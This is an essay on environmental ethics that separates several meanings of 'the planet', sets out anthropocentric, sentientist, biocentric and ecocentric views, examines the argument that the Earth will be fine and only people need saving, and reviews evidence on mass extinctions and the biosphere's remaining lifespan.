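# The Planet and Human Welfare as Objects of Environmental Concern

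## What "the planet" and "concern" can mean

"We must save the planet" is a common way to state the aim of environmental protection. Environmental ethics, the branch of philosophy that studies how people ought to treat the natural world and why, took shape as a discipline in the 1970s. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* traces it to growing public awareness of pollution and vanishing wildlife, which books such as Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) had helped create. Philosophers in the field have disagreed ever since about whether nature deserves protection for its own sake or only because people depend on it. A similar disagreement arises outside philosophy when someone responds to a call to save the planet by saying that the Earth will be fine and only humans are in danger. Whether that is right depends partly on what "the planet" refers to.

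Speakers rarely specify what they mean by "the planet". At the United Nations climate summit in Antalya, Secretary-General António Guterres accused fossil fuel interests of "killing our planet" and shortly afterwards described climate action as a fight "for our lives and our children's future" (*Transcript of remarks made by UN Secretary-General António Guterres*, 2026). He may or may not have meant the same thing by both phrases. The activist Greta Thunberg, who arrived at the summit a day earlier, stressed the need to protect both people and the planet, according to Mongabay's *Greta Thunberg arrives at UN climate talks* (2026), which suggests that she distinguishes between the two.

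### Six senses of "the planet"

"The planet" can mean at least six things, and what would count as destroying it is different for each. A hypothetical warming that kills half of all species but no people helps to distinguish these meanings. The case is unrealistic because people depend on many of the species that would disappear, but it is useful because real disasters tend to harm several of the six things at once.

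Taken literally, the planet is a physical body made of rock and metal. A columnist on the environmental website Resilience has geologist friends who scoff at talk of saving the Earth because the rocky planet will still be there long after humans have gone. To destroy it, something would have to break it up or swallow it, which global warming does not do. The philosopher Simon P. James mentions the expanding sun as a possible end in The Conversation's *Let's protect nature but not merely for the sake of humans*.

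Someone else may care that there is any life on Earth at all. In this sense, destroying the planet means killing everything on it, including the microbes. Losing half of all species would fall far short of that. Donella Meadows, who led the 1972 study *Limits to Growth*, expected that "some form of crabgrass, cockroach, or green gunk" would adapt whatever people did.

A third candidate is the Earth system, meaning life, air, oceans, ice and rock considered as one set of interacting processes. These processes move carbon, water and nitrogen and affect the temperature and chemistry of the surface. The Gaia hypothesis is the stronger idea that life and its surroundings together regulate conditions in ways that keep the Earth habitable. The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty reserves the word "planet" for the Earth system and contrasts it with "the globe", which he treats as a human-centred idea. Ollett,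 in *This Globe Where Man Is Nothing*, describes this as an attempt to make the planet a "humanist category", on a par with the state or capital.

It is harder to say what would destroy a system than what would destroy a rock. The system could count as destroyed only when its processes stop keeping conditions within any habitable range, as they would if the oceans boiled away. A less drastic definition would count it as destroyed when it leaves its present state and settles into another, even though the new state may maintain itself just as well. Whether the warming in the test case destroys the system depends on which definition we use. It probably does not end the system, but it could well end the state the system has been in during human history.

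Much conservation work has a narrower object, the species and ecosystems that exist now. A species ends when its last member dies, and an ecosystem ends when the relations among its members break down. This sense differs from "any life at all" in how it treats recovery. James writes that the biosphere, meaning all living things and the places they inhabit, could take several million years to recover from mass extinctions that humans cause. A mass extinction is the loss of a large share of the world's species in a geologically short time. Recovery would restore the number and variety of species, but it would not bring back the species that died out. In this sense, the warming permanently destroys half the planet's species and many of the ecosystems they made up.

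People can also care about individual organisms. James gives the example of Bukit Barisan Selatan, a national park in Sumatra that is home to the binturong, the slow loris and the Sumatran rhino, and stresses that these animals are "conscious individuals" as well as parts of a planet. Since every organism dies anyway, destruction here has to mean something more specific than death, such as dying early, suffering, or losing the place where that kind of creature can live well. The warming kills every member of the species it wipes out and presumably many members of the others. The size of this loss remains unclear because the number of species is a poor guide to the number of individuals. A rare orchid may have a few hundred living plants, and a common beetle many millions of members.

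Finally, "the planet" is often shorthand for the conditions that people need, such as a tolerable climate, fertile soil and clean water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* (2002) mentions research on "planetary boundaries" and the related idea of a "safe operating space for humanity". Although the boundaries are the Earth's, the idea concerns human safety. In this sense, the planet is destroyed when it can no longer support people or, by a more demanding standard, can no longer support them decently. Nobody dies in the test case, so the conditions for survival hold, but people still lose a good deal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists potential medicines among the things lost with biodiversity, and a source of awe and beauty among those lost with wilderness. So the warming damages the planet in this sense if "need" covers living well, but perhaps not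 if it covers only staying alive.

### Value and moral standing

"Concern" is also ambiguous. A person can care about a forest in the way she cares about a water pipe, or in the way she cares about a friend. Philosophers distinguish instrumental value, which a thing has as a means to something else, from intrinsic value, which it has as an end, whether or not it is useful. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, fruit has instrumental value for the bats that live on it, though few people would call fruit an end in itself. A thing can have both kinds of value. A teacher is useful to her pupils and also matters as a person, and a wild plant that supplies a medicine might matter apart from the medicine. The distinction matters in practice because philosophers commonly agree that a thing's intrinsic value creates a direct duty to protect it, or at least not to damage it, unless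 stronger reasons override that duty.

Something has moral standing if people must take its good into account for its own sake. *Moral status* gives two conditions for this: moral agents have obligations about how they treat the thing, and they have those obligations for the thing's sake. Paintings and cars fail the second. A driver ought not to scratch a neighbour's car, but she owes that to the neighbour, not to the car. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* notes that the question of moral standing arises for trees, species, ecosystems and mountains as well as for people and animals.

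Intrinsic value and moral standing overlap but are not the same. In *Nonhuman Value*, a survey of theories about what matters besides people, Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh (2022) allow that abstract things such as happiness or diversity may have intrinsic value, but it would be strange to say that anyone owes something to diversity. Moral standing also doesn't determine how much a thing counts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes moral standing from moral significance, and some philosophers who grant standing to plants give them far less significance than they give to people.

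### Four views about what matters

Anthropocentrism is the view that only human beings matter for their own sake (strong anthropocentrism), or that they matter far more than anything else (weak anthropocentrism). "Human beings" can include people not yet born, and many anthropocentric writers on the environment base their case on duties to them. Enlightened anthropocentrism holds that all duties concerning nature derive from duties to present and future people, and that these duties are enough to protect nature. On the strong version, even the conditions people need, such as soil and climate, matter only for the sake of the people who depend on them.

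Sentientism is the view that all and only beings that can feel have moral standing. The philosopher Peter Singer's criterion is the capacity for pleasure and pain. Tom Regan, another defender of animals, sets a stricter criterion, including beliefs, memory and a sense of the future. On either account, a forest matters because of the animals that live in it.

Biocentrism extends moral standing to every living organism. Paul Taylor, one of its main defenders, argued that each organism is a "teleological center of life", meaning it strives towards its own good even if it is unaware of doing so. A tree's good is to grow and function as trees do. The view concerns individuals, so a species matters only through its members. Biocentrism can still include concern for the existence of life as such. Owe and colleagues cite Tonn, who argues that the intrinsic value of life on Earth obliges humans to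 ensure its survival, eventually by spreading it into space.

Ecocentrism is the view that wholes such as species, ecosystems or the biosphere matter for their own sake. It derives mainly from the American forester Aldo Leopold, who in 1949 judged actions by whether they tend to preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community". The whole can be a single wood, a region such as the Amazon, or the entire globe. In *Greening the Universe*, Owe (2022) makes the "Earth-life-system", the living and evolving whole that characterises the Earth, the main thing to protect. She also gives intrinsic value to the wellbeing of the organisms inside it, so an ecocentrist can also care about individuals.

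The table shows what people can value for its own sake under each view. Anthropocentrism here means the strong version; under the weak version, anything in the left-hand column could have a little intrinsic value.

| Sense of "the planet" | Anthropocentrism | Sentientism | Biocentrism | Ecocentrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical body | No | No | No | Only if it extends to lifeless nature |
| Any life at all | No | No | Yes, in some versions | Yes |
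| Earth system | No | No | No | Yes |
| Present species and ecosystems | No | No | No | Yes |
| Individual organisms | Humans only | Those that can feel | All | In some versions |
| Conditions people need | As a means | As a means | As a means | As a means |

Few thinkers value the planet as a physical body for its own sake. Holmes Rolston, an American environmental philosopher, sees intrinsic value in mountains, rivers, volcanoes and geysers because they are dynamic and have histories of their own. Owe and colleagues also describe a small group of theories on which more or less everything has intrinsic value, and propose calling them "omnism". Under such a theory, the planet's bare rock would have intrinsic value, as would every other rock in the universe.

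In the test case, the four views disagree about what has been lost. A strong anthropocentrist counts the medicines, beauty and other benefits people would have got from the vanished species. A sentientist also counts the deaths and suffering of animals, and a biocentrist adds the deaths of plants and microbes. An ecocentrist thinks the extinction of a species is a further loss beyond the death of its last member.

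### Three ways to rest on human survival

People sometimes say that environmentalism ultimately rests on concern for human survival. This could be a claim about what motivates environmentalists, what justifies their demands, or what persuades the public.

Evidence about motives has to come from studying people. Owe and colleagues report a survey in which 4% of Swedish adults gave animal welfare no intrinsic value, 43.5% gave it less than human welfare, 49.3% the same and 3.2% more. In two other surveys, 82% of adults in Ohio and 81% in the United States said that wildlife has intrinsic value. So the belief that nature matters for itself is common outside philosophy, at least in these places. But the surveys covered the general public, not environmentalists in particular, and the beliefs people report may not be what motivates them to join a campaign.

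What justifies environmental concern is a separate question from what motivates it, and no survey could settle it. Someone may campaign against whaling out of love for whales even if human interests alone would justify stopping it. The question is whether every sound environmental demand follows from duties to people. Enlightened anthropocentrists think that the important ones do. Supporters of deep ecology, a movement named by the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess, hold as the first principle of their platform that the flourishing of human and non-human life has value in itself. Governments have endorsed a similar idea in the UN's biodiversity convention, whose preamble opens with the "intrinsic value of biological diversity". This shows that states were willing to sign such a justification, but it is weak evidence of why they signed.

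An essayist on the website Edge considers the idea that people will more readily save the planet than their fellow human beings, and calls it unpleasant and cynical. The essayist thinks that people are in danger and the planet is not. Similarly, Meadows wrote that a headline like "Requiem for the Atmosphere" would be more accurate than talk of a dying planet but would not excite many readers. Both remarks are guesses about audiences. If they are right, talk of the planet is good rhetoric even when the danger is to people, and a campaign's wording is weak evidence of the reasons behind it.

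The three can differ within a single position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "cynical anthropocentrism" on which only human interests justify protecting nature, but people protect it better if they believe that it matters for itself. Someone who holds this view has a human-centred reason to encourage a motive that is not human-centred, and may have to hide that reason from others and even from herself. Owe rejects anthropocentrism but makes a similar practical point, since she recommends ecocentrism partly because humans, too, will be better off if they value nature for itself.

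"Survival" is also a stronger word than most of these positions require. Anthroecology's *Save the planet?* dismisses warnings of imminent human extinction as fearmongering and argues that people should look after the environment because they will live better if they do. Someone who agrees can hold that environmentalism is based on human welfare but not on human survival.

### Existential risk and longtermism

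An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. His definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", a phrase that leaves out most of the living world.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. This is close to the definition that the philosopher William MacAskill later settled on in *Longtermism* (2019). According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Longtermism*, the view rests on the ideas that future people matter morally, that there could be very many of them, and that what people do now can affect how good or bad the future is.

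Both definitions allow concern for other species, but the usual focus is on people and any intelligent beings that may succeed them. Owe, who works on global catastrophic risk, says that, unlike most of her colleagues, she defines catastrophe for the whole Earth-life-system. Warming that killed half of all species but no people would clearly be a catastrophe by her definition, but it would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's only if the loss later ended intelligent life or severely and permanently damaged its prospects.

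## The argument that the Earth will be fine and only people need saving

The argument that the Earth will be fine is several decades old, and its proponents include scientists, a comedian and a United Nations official. Most of them accepted that pollution, warming and extinction are serious, but disagreed with other environmentalists about who is in danger.

### Where the argument comes from

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould gave an early version of this argument in "The Golden Rule", a 1990 essay in the magazine *Natural History*. He was responding to a dispute over development on Mount Graham in Arizona, the home of a rare red squirrel. Defenders of development had borrowed from palaeontology the idea that every species eventually dies out, and argued that losing the squirrel was therefore part of the natural order. The blogger bending_sickle collected long extracts from the essay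 in *The Golden Rule*. In them, Gould agrees that all species die out but rejects the conclusion about the squirrel. He wrote that people are "virtually powerless over the earth" on a geological timescale, and estimated that all nuclear arsenals together have one ten-thousandth of the power of the asteroid that may have killed the dinosaurs. But full recovery from the worst extinctions can take ten million years or more, and *Homo sapiens* may be only 250,000 years old, so Gould thought that eventual recovery has no bearing on what extinction means today. He thought giving up the squirrels because all species eventually die made about as much sense as leaving a child's curable infection untreated because all humans are mortal.

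Two years later the comedian George Carlin used similar facts in "The Planet Is Fine", a routine he recorded in New York on 25 April 1992 for the HBO special *Jammin’ In New York*. Carlin compared the planet's four and a half billion years with about two hundred years of heavy industry and predicted that the planet would "shake us off like a bad case of fleas". He also called it a "self-correcting system" whose air and water will recover. That line, reproduced on the quotation site WIST (2025), sounds rather like the Gaia hypothesis. He added that environmentalists care only about having "a clean place to live". People cite the routine in earnest. The Canadian journalist Draper (2017) reprinted it in *The Planet is Fine. We Are Going Away!* as "more prophetic than ever".

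Oliver Morton, then chief news and features editor at the journal *Nature*, argued that climate change threatens people much more than the planet. He was answering the website Edge's annual question, *What Is Your Dangerous Idea?* (2006), which invited ideas that are dangerous because they might be true. Edge's *Ban all schools?* gives his essay the title "Our planet is not in peril". In Morton's view, a planet that survived the late Permian, when the largest known mass extinction took place, is in little danger from a quintupling of the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide or the death of half its species. But he wrote that climate change could threaten the food security of hundreds of millions of subsistence farmers and herders. He found it cynical to suppose that people will sooner save the planet than each other, and thought the response should be based on "human solidarity".

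The futurist Jamais Cascio published "The Earth Will Be Just Fine, Thank You" on Earth Day 2008, and Memex's blog post *The Earth Will Be Just Fine, Thank You* (2008) reproduced part of it the next day. Cascio called saving the Earth the "grand myth of environmentalism". He thought that if atmospheric carbon quadrupled for 10,000 years, it would be a passing blip for the planet. He considered civilisation more fragile because it depends on topsoil, clean water, carbon cycles and biodiversity. io9's *It’s Not Earth Day — It’s Human Civilization Day* quotes a passage in which he wrote that civilisation could not recover from the kinds of assault the planet has survived.

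Two later versions of the argument come from people inside environmental institutions. Peter Kareiva, a former chief scientist of The Nature Conservancy, a large American conservation organisation, is known for describing nature as resilient. The Conversation quotes him as saying that even after a massive extinction "slowly the number of species will recover", so people should worry instead about the quality of their own lives. Satya Tripathi, then a UN assistant secretary-general, was concerned with human survival. He told a conference in March 2021 that people should "be very selfish" and admit that they are helping themselves. According to the National Catholic Reporter, he said that tackling global warming is "the only way we'll remain viable as a species".

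The biologist Alexander Pyron used similar premises to argue for less protection in *We don't need to save endangered species. Extinction is part of evolution* (The Washington Post, 2017). "The only reason we should conserve biodiversity is for ourselves," he wrote, as quoted by the radio station WYPR. He thought the planet and humanity could probably survive or even thrive with fewer species. *Biologist argues that we don't need to save endangered species* (Why Evolution Is True, 2017) reports that he partly retreated after heavy criticism, saying he had "succumbed to a temptation to sensationalize" parts of his case.

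### Three tests of "fine"

These writers mean different things by "fine". Carlin's main point is that the planet "isn't going anywhere", and by that test the Earth is fine as long as it physically survives. For Kareiva, the number of species has to return to something like its old level. Morton's test is chemical. He strongly suspected that the Earth had not lost "a single basic biogeochemical innovation" in four billion years. These innovations are the chemical abilities, such as photosynthesis, with which organisms drive biogeochemical cycles, the movement of elements such as carbon, nitrogen and sulphur through living things, air, water and rock.

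The tests agree about some disasters and disagree about others. The table shows whether the Earth would pass each of them.

| Disaster | The physical body persists | Species numbers recover | No basic chemical cycle is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all species die out | Yes | Yes, over millions of years | Yes |
| Only microbes survive | Yes | Only if plants and animals evolve again | Probably |
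| All life dies | Yes | No | No |
| The expanding sun swallows the Earth | No | No | No |

Microbes can carry out photosynthesis and move nitrogen and sulphur around, so a planet without animals or trees could be fine by Morton's test. Whether people could cause anything as bad as the second or third disaster is a question for geology and biology.

The Earth would still pass all three tests if half of all species died, because none of the tests depends on which species are lost. American Scientist's *The Real Biodiversity Crisis* estimates that diversity generally took a few million years to recover after each of the five great past extinctions. Ritchie (2022), in *Extinction in the Anthropocene*, suggests that human activity could lead, millions of years from now, to more species than the Earth has ever had. Today's extinctions would then count as an improvement by the numbers test. Few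 people who oppose these extinctions would feel reassured by this, which suggests that the total number of species was never their main concern. Morton considered the related idea that mass extinctions are good because they make room for new kinds of life, but thought it probably went too far.

### The premises

The philosopher Simon P. James, whose essay in The Conversation Rationale Magazine (2023) reprinted, reconstructs the reasoning behind remarks like Kareiva's and Tripathi's. With one unstated step added, it goes like this:

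1. The Earth recovers from anything people do to it.
2. What recovers does not need protecting.
3. People protect the environment either for the planet's sake or for their own.
4. So when people have reason to protect the environment, they have it for their own sake.

The conclusion is conditional because the three premises don't show that anyone has a reason to act. That may be why a writer at Grist associates the argument with people who want to belittle environmentalism. The writer grants that the planet will survive and eventually regenerate new species, but asks "so what?" Morton and Cascio have an answer because they add the premise that people are vulnerable. That premise is their reason to act, and it would be one even if the planet were vulnerable too.

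"The Earth" also has to mean the same thing throughout the argument. If it means the ball of rock, premise 1 is true, but premise 3 is hard to believe, because hardly anyone campaigns for the sake of rock. If it means the species that exist now, premise 3 is more plausible, but premise 1 is false, because extinct species do not come back. The argument can seem stronger than it is to a reader who thinks of the rock in premise 1 and the species in premise 3.

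### Does recovery make protection unnecessary?

Premise 2 is hard to accept when applied to people. Suppose a pandemic killed 90% of humanity. About 800 million people would remain, roughly as many as were alive in the mid-eighteenth century. If the population then grew by 1% a year, it would return to eight billion in about 230 years, a very short time by geological standards. Humanity would have recovered in the sense in which Kareiva expects the number of species to recover, but nobody would call that fine, because more than seven billion people would have died and the billions born later would be different people.

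An anthropocentrist can object that each person matters as an individual, whereas one beetle species is as good as another, so new species can make up for lost ones but new people cannot make up for the dead. She may be right about beetles, but she has given up premise 2 as a general principle for the narrower claim that non-human things are replaceable. Biocentrists, ecocentrists and many sentientists deny that claim, and the Earth's toughness is no evidence for it. The argument therefore assumes much of what it was meant to prove.

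The pandemic also shows that the slogan usually involves two standards. People who use it judge the planet by whether it will be flourishing in ten million years, but they judge humanity by what happens to people alive now and their children. Humanity would also survive most disasters if judged over ten million years, and a great many animals are in as much trouble as we are over the next few decades. The contrast holds under a single standard only if humans die out and the rest of life recovers, which is what Carlin predicted. Morton didn't predict this; he worried that poor people would lose their food supply.

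Another argument reaches the same conclusion without premise 2. Grist's *Hard green* starts from the Permian extinction about 251 million years ago, which killed 90% of marine species and 70% of land vertebrates. The columnist argues that if animals and ecosystems had value in themselves, this would be a far worse tragedy than anything in human history, yet nobody feels that it is a tragedy. On this view, the present set of species is special because "this set includes us".

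This challenge is stronger than the appeal to recovery because it points to an uncomfortable implication of belief in intrinsic value, but defenders of that belief can accept the implication. Feelings are a poor guide to how bad remote events were. Hardly anyone today grieves for the victims of the Black Death, but that doesn't mean those people didn't matter. We also tend to feel more strongly about harm that someone caused and could have avoided, and no one was responsible for the Permian extinction. The columnist, too, values more than survival, and holds that a good human life needs a biosphere that is rich and beautiful as well as habitable.

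### Are the planet and ourselves the only options?

James, a professor of philosophy at Durham University, replies that premise 3 is a false dilemma. He again uses the example of Bukit Barisan Selatan, the Sumatran national park. If growers levelled its forest for coffee plantations, the planet would be just fine. The people he criticises would presumably still want to protect the forest for the material goods it supplies or its cultural value to some people. James accepts those reasons but thinks they leave out the animals that live there. Following the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, he holds that these animals deserve to flourish and need places where they can. Someone can therefore protect the forest for the animals' sake, which is neither selfish nor a way of saving the planet.

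The example works because the planet's resilience does not help the animals. A displaced tiger gains nothing if another large predator evolves several million years later. An anthropocentrist can still reply that animals have no moral standing, or too little to matter here. That would restore premise 3, but she would need a separate argument about animals, which neither Carlin nor Kareiva gives in the remarks people quote.

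Biocentrists and ecocentrists would also add the trees, the species and the forest itself to James's list. None of these is a human being or the planet as a whole.

Some people associated with the argument don't fully accept premise 3. Gould said that he would "stoutly defend species" and described the Mount Graham squirrel as worth preserving in its own right. He wanted to preserve environments for the comfort and decency of human lives and those of "fellow species". Tripathi, after telling his audience to be selfish, also asked them to be "compassionate to fellow beings, not just humans". He may have been criticising the vanity of people who see themselves as the planet's rescuers more than making a claim about what has value. Gould similarly complained that the image of humans as stewards of a fragile planet came from "the old sin of pride".

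The Earth's durability has no bearing on Carlin's claim about motives. An activist who wrongly believes that all life is about to end may still sincerely want to save the planet, just as someone can sincerely try to rescue a swimmer who turns out not to be drowning.

### Scale, and whether talk of the planet helps

In *The Scale of Our Ecological Crisis* (1998), the sociologist John Bellamy Foster defends talk of a planet in danger. He was responding to the geographer David Harvey, who had criticised Foster's book *The Vulnerable Planet* (1994) as apocalyptic. Harvey held that it is "materially impossible for us to destroy the planet earth" and that the worst people can do is make life less comfortable for themselves, while affecting other species in some good and some bad ways.

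Foster's reply draws on Gould. He concedes that the biosphere will recover over tens of millions of years, and that people can barely reduce the diversity of bacteria. But he thinks this is the wrong scale for judging a human crisis. Most people find it hard to think even in centuries, and ten million years is longer than most species last. By the "destruction of the planet", Foster meant making it "unusable for human purposes". He also argues that more than comfort is at stake, citing the 1992 "World Scientists' Warning to Humanity", in which 1,575 scientists warned that human practices might leave the living world "unable to sustain life in the manner that we know".

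This is a good defence of the phrase, but it supports much of what Carlin and Morton argued. Foster uses "the planet" mainly to mean the conditions that people need, and in that sense the planet may well not be fine. He calls his position an "essential anthropocentrism", although he also includes the species most closely connected with people. He disagrees with Harvey about how bad things could get, but would agree with Morton, who wrote eight years later, that the planet will outlast us and that the main reason to act is that people will get hurt.

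The point about scale applies to other animals too, although Foster describes the concern with near timescales as parochial, a matter of what humans care about. A tiger lives for a couple of decades at most, so recovery in ten million years is as irrelevant to a tiger as it is to a person. Gould made the same point when he called mass extinctions "decidedly unpleasant for species in the throes of their power".

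Foster and Morton disagree about the effects of planetary language. Foster thinks that people will probably respond on a large enough scale only if they identify their own fate with the planet's. Morton thinks the language backfires by giving opponents of climate action an easy target, because the claim that the planet is dying is false. He thinks it may also make people feel helpless, because they are flattered to think that their way of life threatens a whole planet and then conclude that so large a problem is beyond them. He adds that many people in rich countries believe that the planet is in danger without believing that they are, which may be why they don't press harder for change. Morton presents some of this as suspicion, and neither he nor Foster gives data for his view, so the dispute remains open.

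Morton argues that concern for the planet's health leads people to prefer preventing change to adapting to it, even though adaptation will often be the more rational response. This can be true for people. Sea walls, irrigation and hardier crops can protect a town or a farm from changes that it is too late to stop. But these measures do little for a coral reef, and a sea wall can harm beach wildlife. Preventing warming helps people, reefs and wildlife. How far to prefer adaptation therefore depends partly on whether only people matter, so Morton's argument is most persuasive to those who already think so.

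### What is left of the argument

The argument does succeed against one position, that of someone who cares only about people and about the continued existence of some life on Earth. If microbes, at least, will survive whatever people do, her second concern gives her almost no reason to cut emissions or protect forests. The expanding sun is a greater threat to life's existence than carbon dioxide is. Her case for environmental action therefore has to rest on human beings, as the argument concludes. But someone who wants today's reefs or rhinos to survive can accept every geological fact that Gould and Morton cite and still have all her reasons to protect them.

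The other half of the slogan, that people do need saving, is also open to doubt. Trembath, in *Protecting Nature Because We Want To, Not Because We Have To*, responds to Carlin's routine by pointing out that human wellbeing has so far risen while the rest of nature has declined, a pattern known as the "environmentalist's paradox". He attributes this to technology, which has made people less dependent on the ecosystems around them. He admits that people still need nature, including rain, photosynthesis and the greenhouse effect, and that Earth could someday become uninhabitable for them. But he finds it at least as conceivable that humanity will grow in numbers and wealth on a planet with less and less non-human life. In that case both the planet and the people would be fine by the standards of the original argument, and people would protect the remaining wildlife only if they wanted to.

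## How much damage the Earth and its life can survive

Carlin, Morton and the other writers who say that the Earth will be fine rely on the disasters it has already survived. How far the record supports them depends on what they mean by "the planet". No weapon or industry could destroy the physical body, because pulling it apart against its own gravity would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a week. Claims about the planet in its other senses need evidence from climate science and palaeontology.

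### Could people end all life?

The usual scenario in which warming kills everything is a runaway greenhouse. Warm oceans give off water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, so warming leads to more warming. Normally this stops because a hotter planet also radiates more heat to space. But only a limited amount of heat can escape through a very humid atmosphere. If the planet absorbs more sunlight than that, its temperature keeps rising until the oceans have evaporated.

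Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026) report in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* that one detailed climate model reaches this point when sunlight is about 10% stronger than today, and another when it is about 21% stronger. In their own simulations, with sunlight 14% stronger and carbon dioxide unchanged, the climate still stabilized at an average surface temperature of 36°C, about 21 degrees hotter than now.

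Heating by carbon dioxide from fossil fuels can be compared with heating by a brighter Sun. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, and each doubling of carbon dioxide traps roughly another 4. The quintupling that Morton considered is a little over two doublings, so it would trap about 9 watts, as much as sunlight almost 4% stronger would add. Matching even the lower threshold would take six doublings, or 64 times the pre-industrial level. The comparison is rough, because clouds may respond differently to the two kinds of heating, but a quintupling falls well short of that threshold.

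*The timing and nature of marine ecosystem recovery* (Nicholls, Wignall and colleagues, 2026) describes a hot spell within five million years of the end-Permian extinction, when tropical sea surfaces passed 38°C. The oceans did not boil away, even though the Sun was only about 2% fainter than it is today. Burning fossil fuels is therefore very unlikely to cause a runaway greenhouse, although no model can rule it out completely.

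A large asteroid does much of its damage through darkness and cold. *Forty years later* (Marshall, Reddin and Dunhill, 2023), a review of past mass extinctions, cites models of the impact that ended the Cretaceous 66 million years ago. In these models the Earth cooled by 26°C or more, temperatures stayed below freezing for 3 to 16 years, and debris blocked enough sunlight to reduce photosynthesis for a few years. Birds, mammals and flowering plants survived. If Gould was right that the world's nuclear arsenals have one ten-thousandth of that asteroid's power, a nuclear war is very unlikely to sterilise the planet. Microbes would be even harder to kill. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) mentions hot-spring bacteria that photosynthesise at 74°C. Other microbes live deep in rock, where darkness and frost at the surface would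 hardly affect them.

Life's survival through all these events is weaker evidence of its resilience than it looks, because nobody would be here to observe it if one of them had killed everything. The physical estimates don't have this problem, but they cover only dangers that scientists know how to model. A future technology with no natural counterpart might behave differently.

### How long life has left

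The Sun will eventually end all life on Earth, which people probably cannot do. It brightens as it ages. Haqq-Misra and Wolf use a standard formula for the strength of sunlight relative to today's, 1/(1 − 0.38*t*/4.55), where *t* is the time from now in billions of years. Sunlight will be about 9% stronger in one billion years and 20% stronger in two billion.

How the Sun's gradual brightening affects life depends on a natural thermostat. Volcanoes release carbon dioxide. Rain dissolves some of it and reacts with silicate rocks, a process called weathering. Rivers carry the products to the sea, where they end up as carbonate rock. Weathering is faster in a warm climate, so a hotter Earth removes more carbon dioxide and cools again over about half a million years. To keep temperatures down under a brighter Sun, weathering must remove more and more carbon dioxide, until plants have too little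 for photosynthesis. If weathering responds only weakly to heat, carbon dioxide will stay higher and plants will eventually die of heat instead.

In 1982 James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield estimated that photosynthetic life would last only another 100 million years. They assumed that it would end when carbon dioxide fell to 150 parts per million, the minimum most plants need. Ten years later Ken Caldeira and James Kasting raised the estimate to 900 million years, because plants such as maize and sugar cane can survive on about 10 parts per million. Most later estimates were also near one billion years.

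Graham and colleagues changed two of the assumptions behind those figures. Earlier models typically assumed that weathering speeds up by a factor of about 2.7 for every 10 to 20 degrees of warming, but recent data suggest that this takes 30 to 40 degrees. With the weaker response, carbon dioxide falls more slowly and even rises again for a time, so plants don't starve for lack of it. They also raised the temperature limit for land plants from 50°C to 65°C. Their evidence includes a grass that stays healthy when its roots are exposed to 65°C daily for weeks, provided they host a particular fungus that carries a particular virus. On these assumptions, land plants last another 1.6 to 1.86 billion years, depending on which temperature limit applies.

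Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025), in *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, then added seafloor weathering and random swings in volcanic activity to the model. Strong seafloor weathering shortened the biosphere's future by about 300 million years, but still left more than a billion. The volcanic swings mattered little unless they were very large. In the most extreme case, land plants died out within 800 million years in 84% of simulations, but those swings were larger than any that geologists have reconstructed for the past billion years.

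Using a three-dimensional climate model, Haqq-Misra and Wolf estimated that plant life could last another 1.35 to 1.87 billion years. If too little carbon dioxide is what ends it, their upper estimate is 1.84 billion years, which assumes that some plants, such as cacti, can live on one part per million. They call that threshold tentative because there are no laboratory data to test it. In the climate model with the earliest runaway greenhouse, plant life would end sooner, after about 1.1 billion years. Microbes might survive near the poles and on high ground for up to 2.8 billion years.

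Current emissions do not affect any of these dates, because weathering will have removed the extra carbon dioxide long before then. There is also time for recovery, since even ten million years would be less than 1% of the time that plants probably have left.

### What mass extinctions destroyed

The end-Permian extinction, the largest known, began when volcanic eruptions in Siberia set off extreme warming and left much of the ocean short of oxygen. The often-cited estimate that up to 96% of marine species died out is probably too high.

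Palaeontologists usually estimate species losses from counts of lost genera, which are groups of closely related species, because fossils often lack the features that distinguish one species from another. A genus disappears only when its last species does, so the percentage of species lost is normally higher than the percentage of genera lost. If every genus had three species, each with an independent 81% chance of dying out, about 53% of genera would disappear (0.81 × 0.81 × 0.81). Actual estimates for the end-Permian extinction range from 56% to 69% of marine genera.

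Two corrections lower the estimate of species lost. First, related species tend to die out together, so whole genera disappear with fewer species deaths than if species died out independently. Second, species also die out in ordinary times. Marshall and colleagues calculate that about 90% of species would disappear without any catastrophe in 7.4 million years, the average length of the intervals in early studies of mass extinction. Stanley made both corrections in *Estimates of the magnitudes of major marine mass extinctions in earth history* (2016) and concluded that the end-Permian crisis killed about 81% of marine species. Survivors included members of more than 220 families, according to the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *New study revises estimate of the greatest mass extinction*.

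The conventional estimate is that the end-Cretaceous extinction, which killed all the dinosaurs except birds, eliminated at least 75% of species, a common threshold for calling an event a mass extinction. But Marshall and colleagues point out that, on Stanley's figures, four of the "Big Five" extinctions, including the end-Cretaceous, fall short of that threshold, and only the end-Permian passes it.

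All these percentages cover only part of marine life. Douglas Erwin and Shuzhong Shen explain in the interview *Mass extinctions, their causes and consequences* that the marine fossil record consists mostly of common, widespread, shallow-water species with hard skeletons. We know much less about losses in the deep sea or among insects.

### How long recovery took

Estimates of how long life took to recover from the end-Permian extinction depend on what is measured. Nicholls and colleagues report that the number of kinds of marine animal took at least five million years to return to its old level. That figure corrects for uneven sampling of fossils; without the correction, the recovery appears to have taken some 80 million years. Complex ecosystems on the continental shelves, with animal-built reefs and large predators, took 8 to 10 million years to recover. The old balance between swimming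 animals and those living on the seabed did not return until the Late Triassic, at least 15 million years after the extinction. *A multiscale view of the Phanerozoic fossil record*, which measures the stability of the groupings into which marine fossils fall, puts full recovery in the Early Jurassic, some 50 million years after the extinction.

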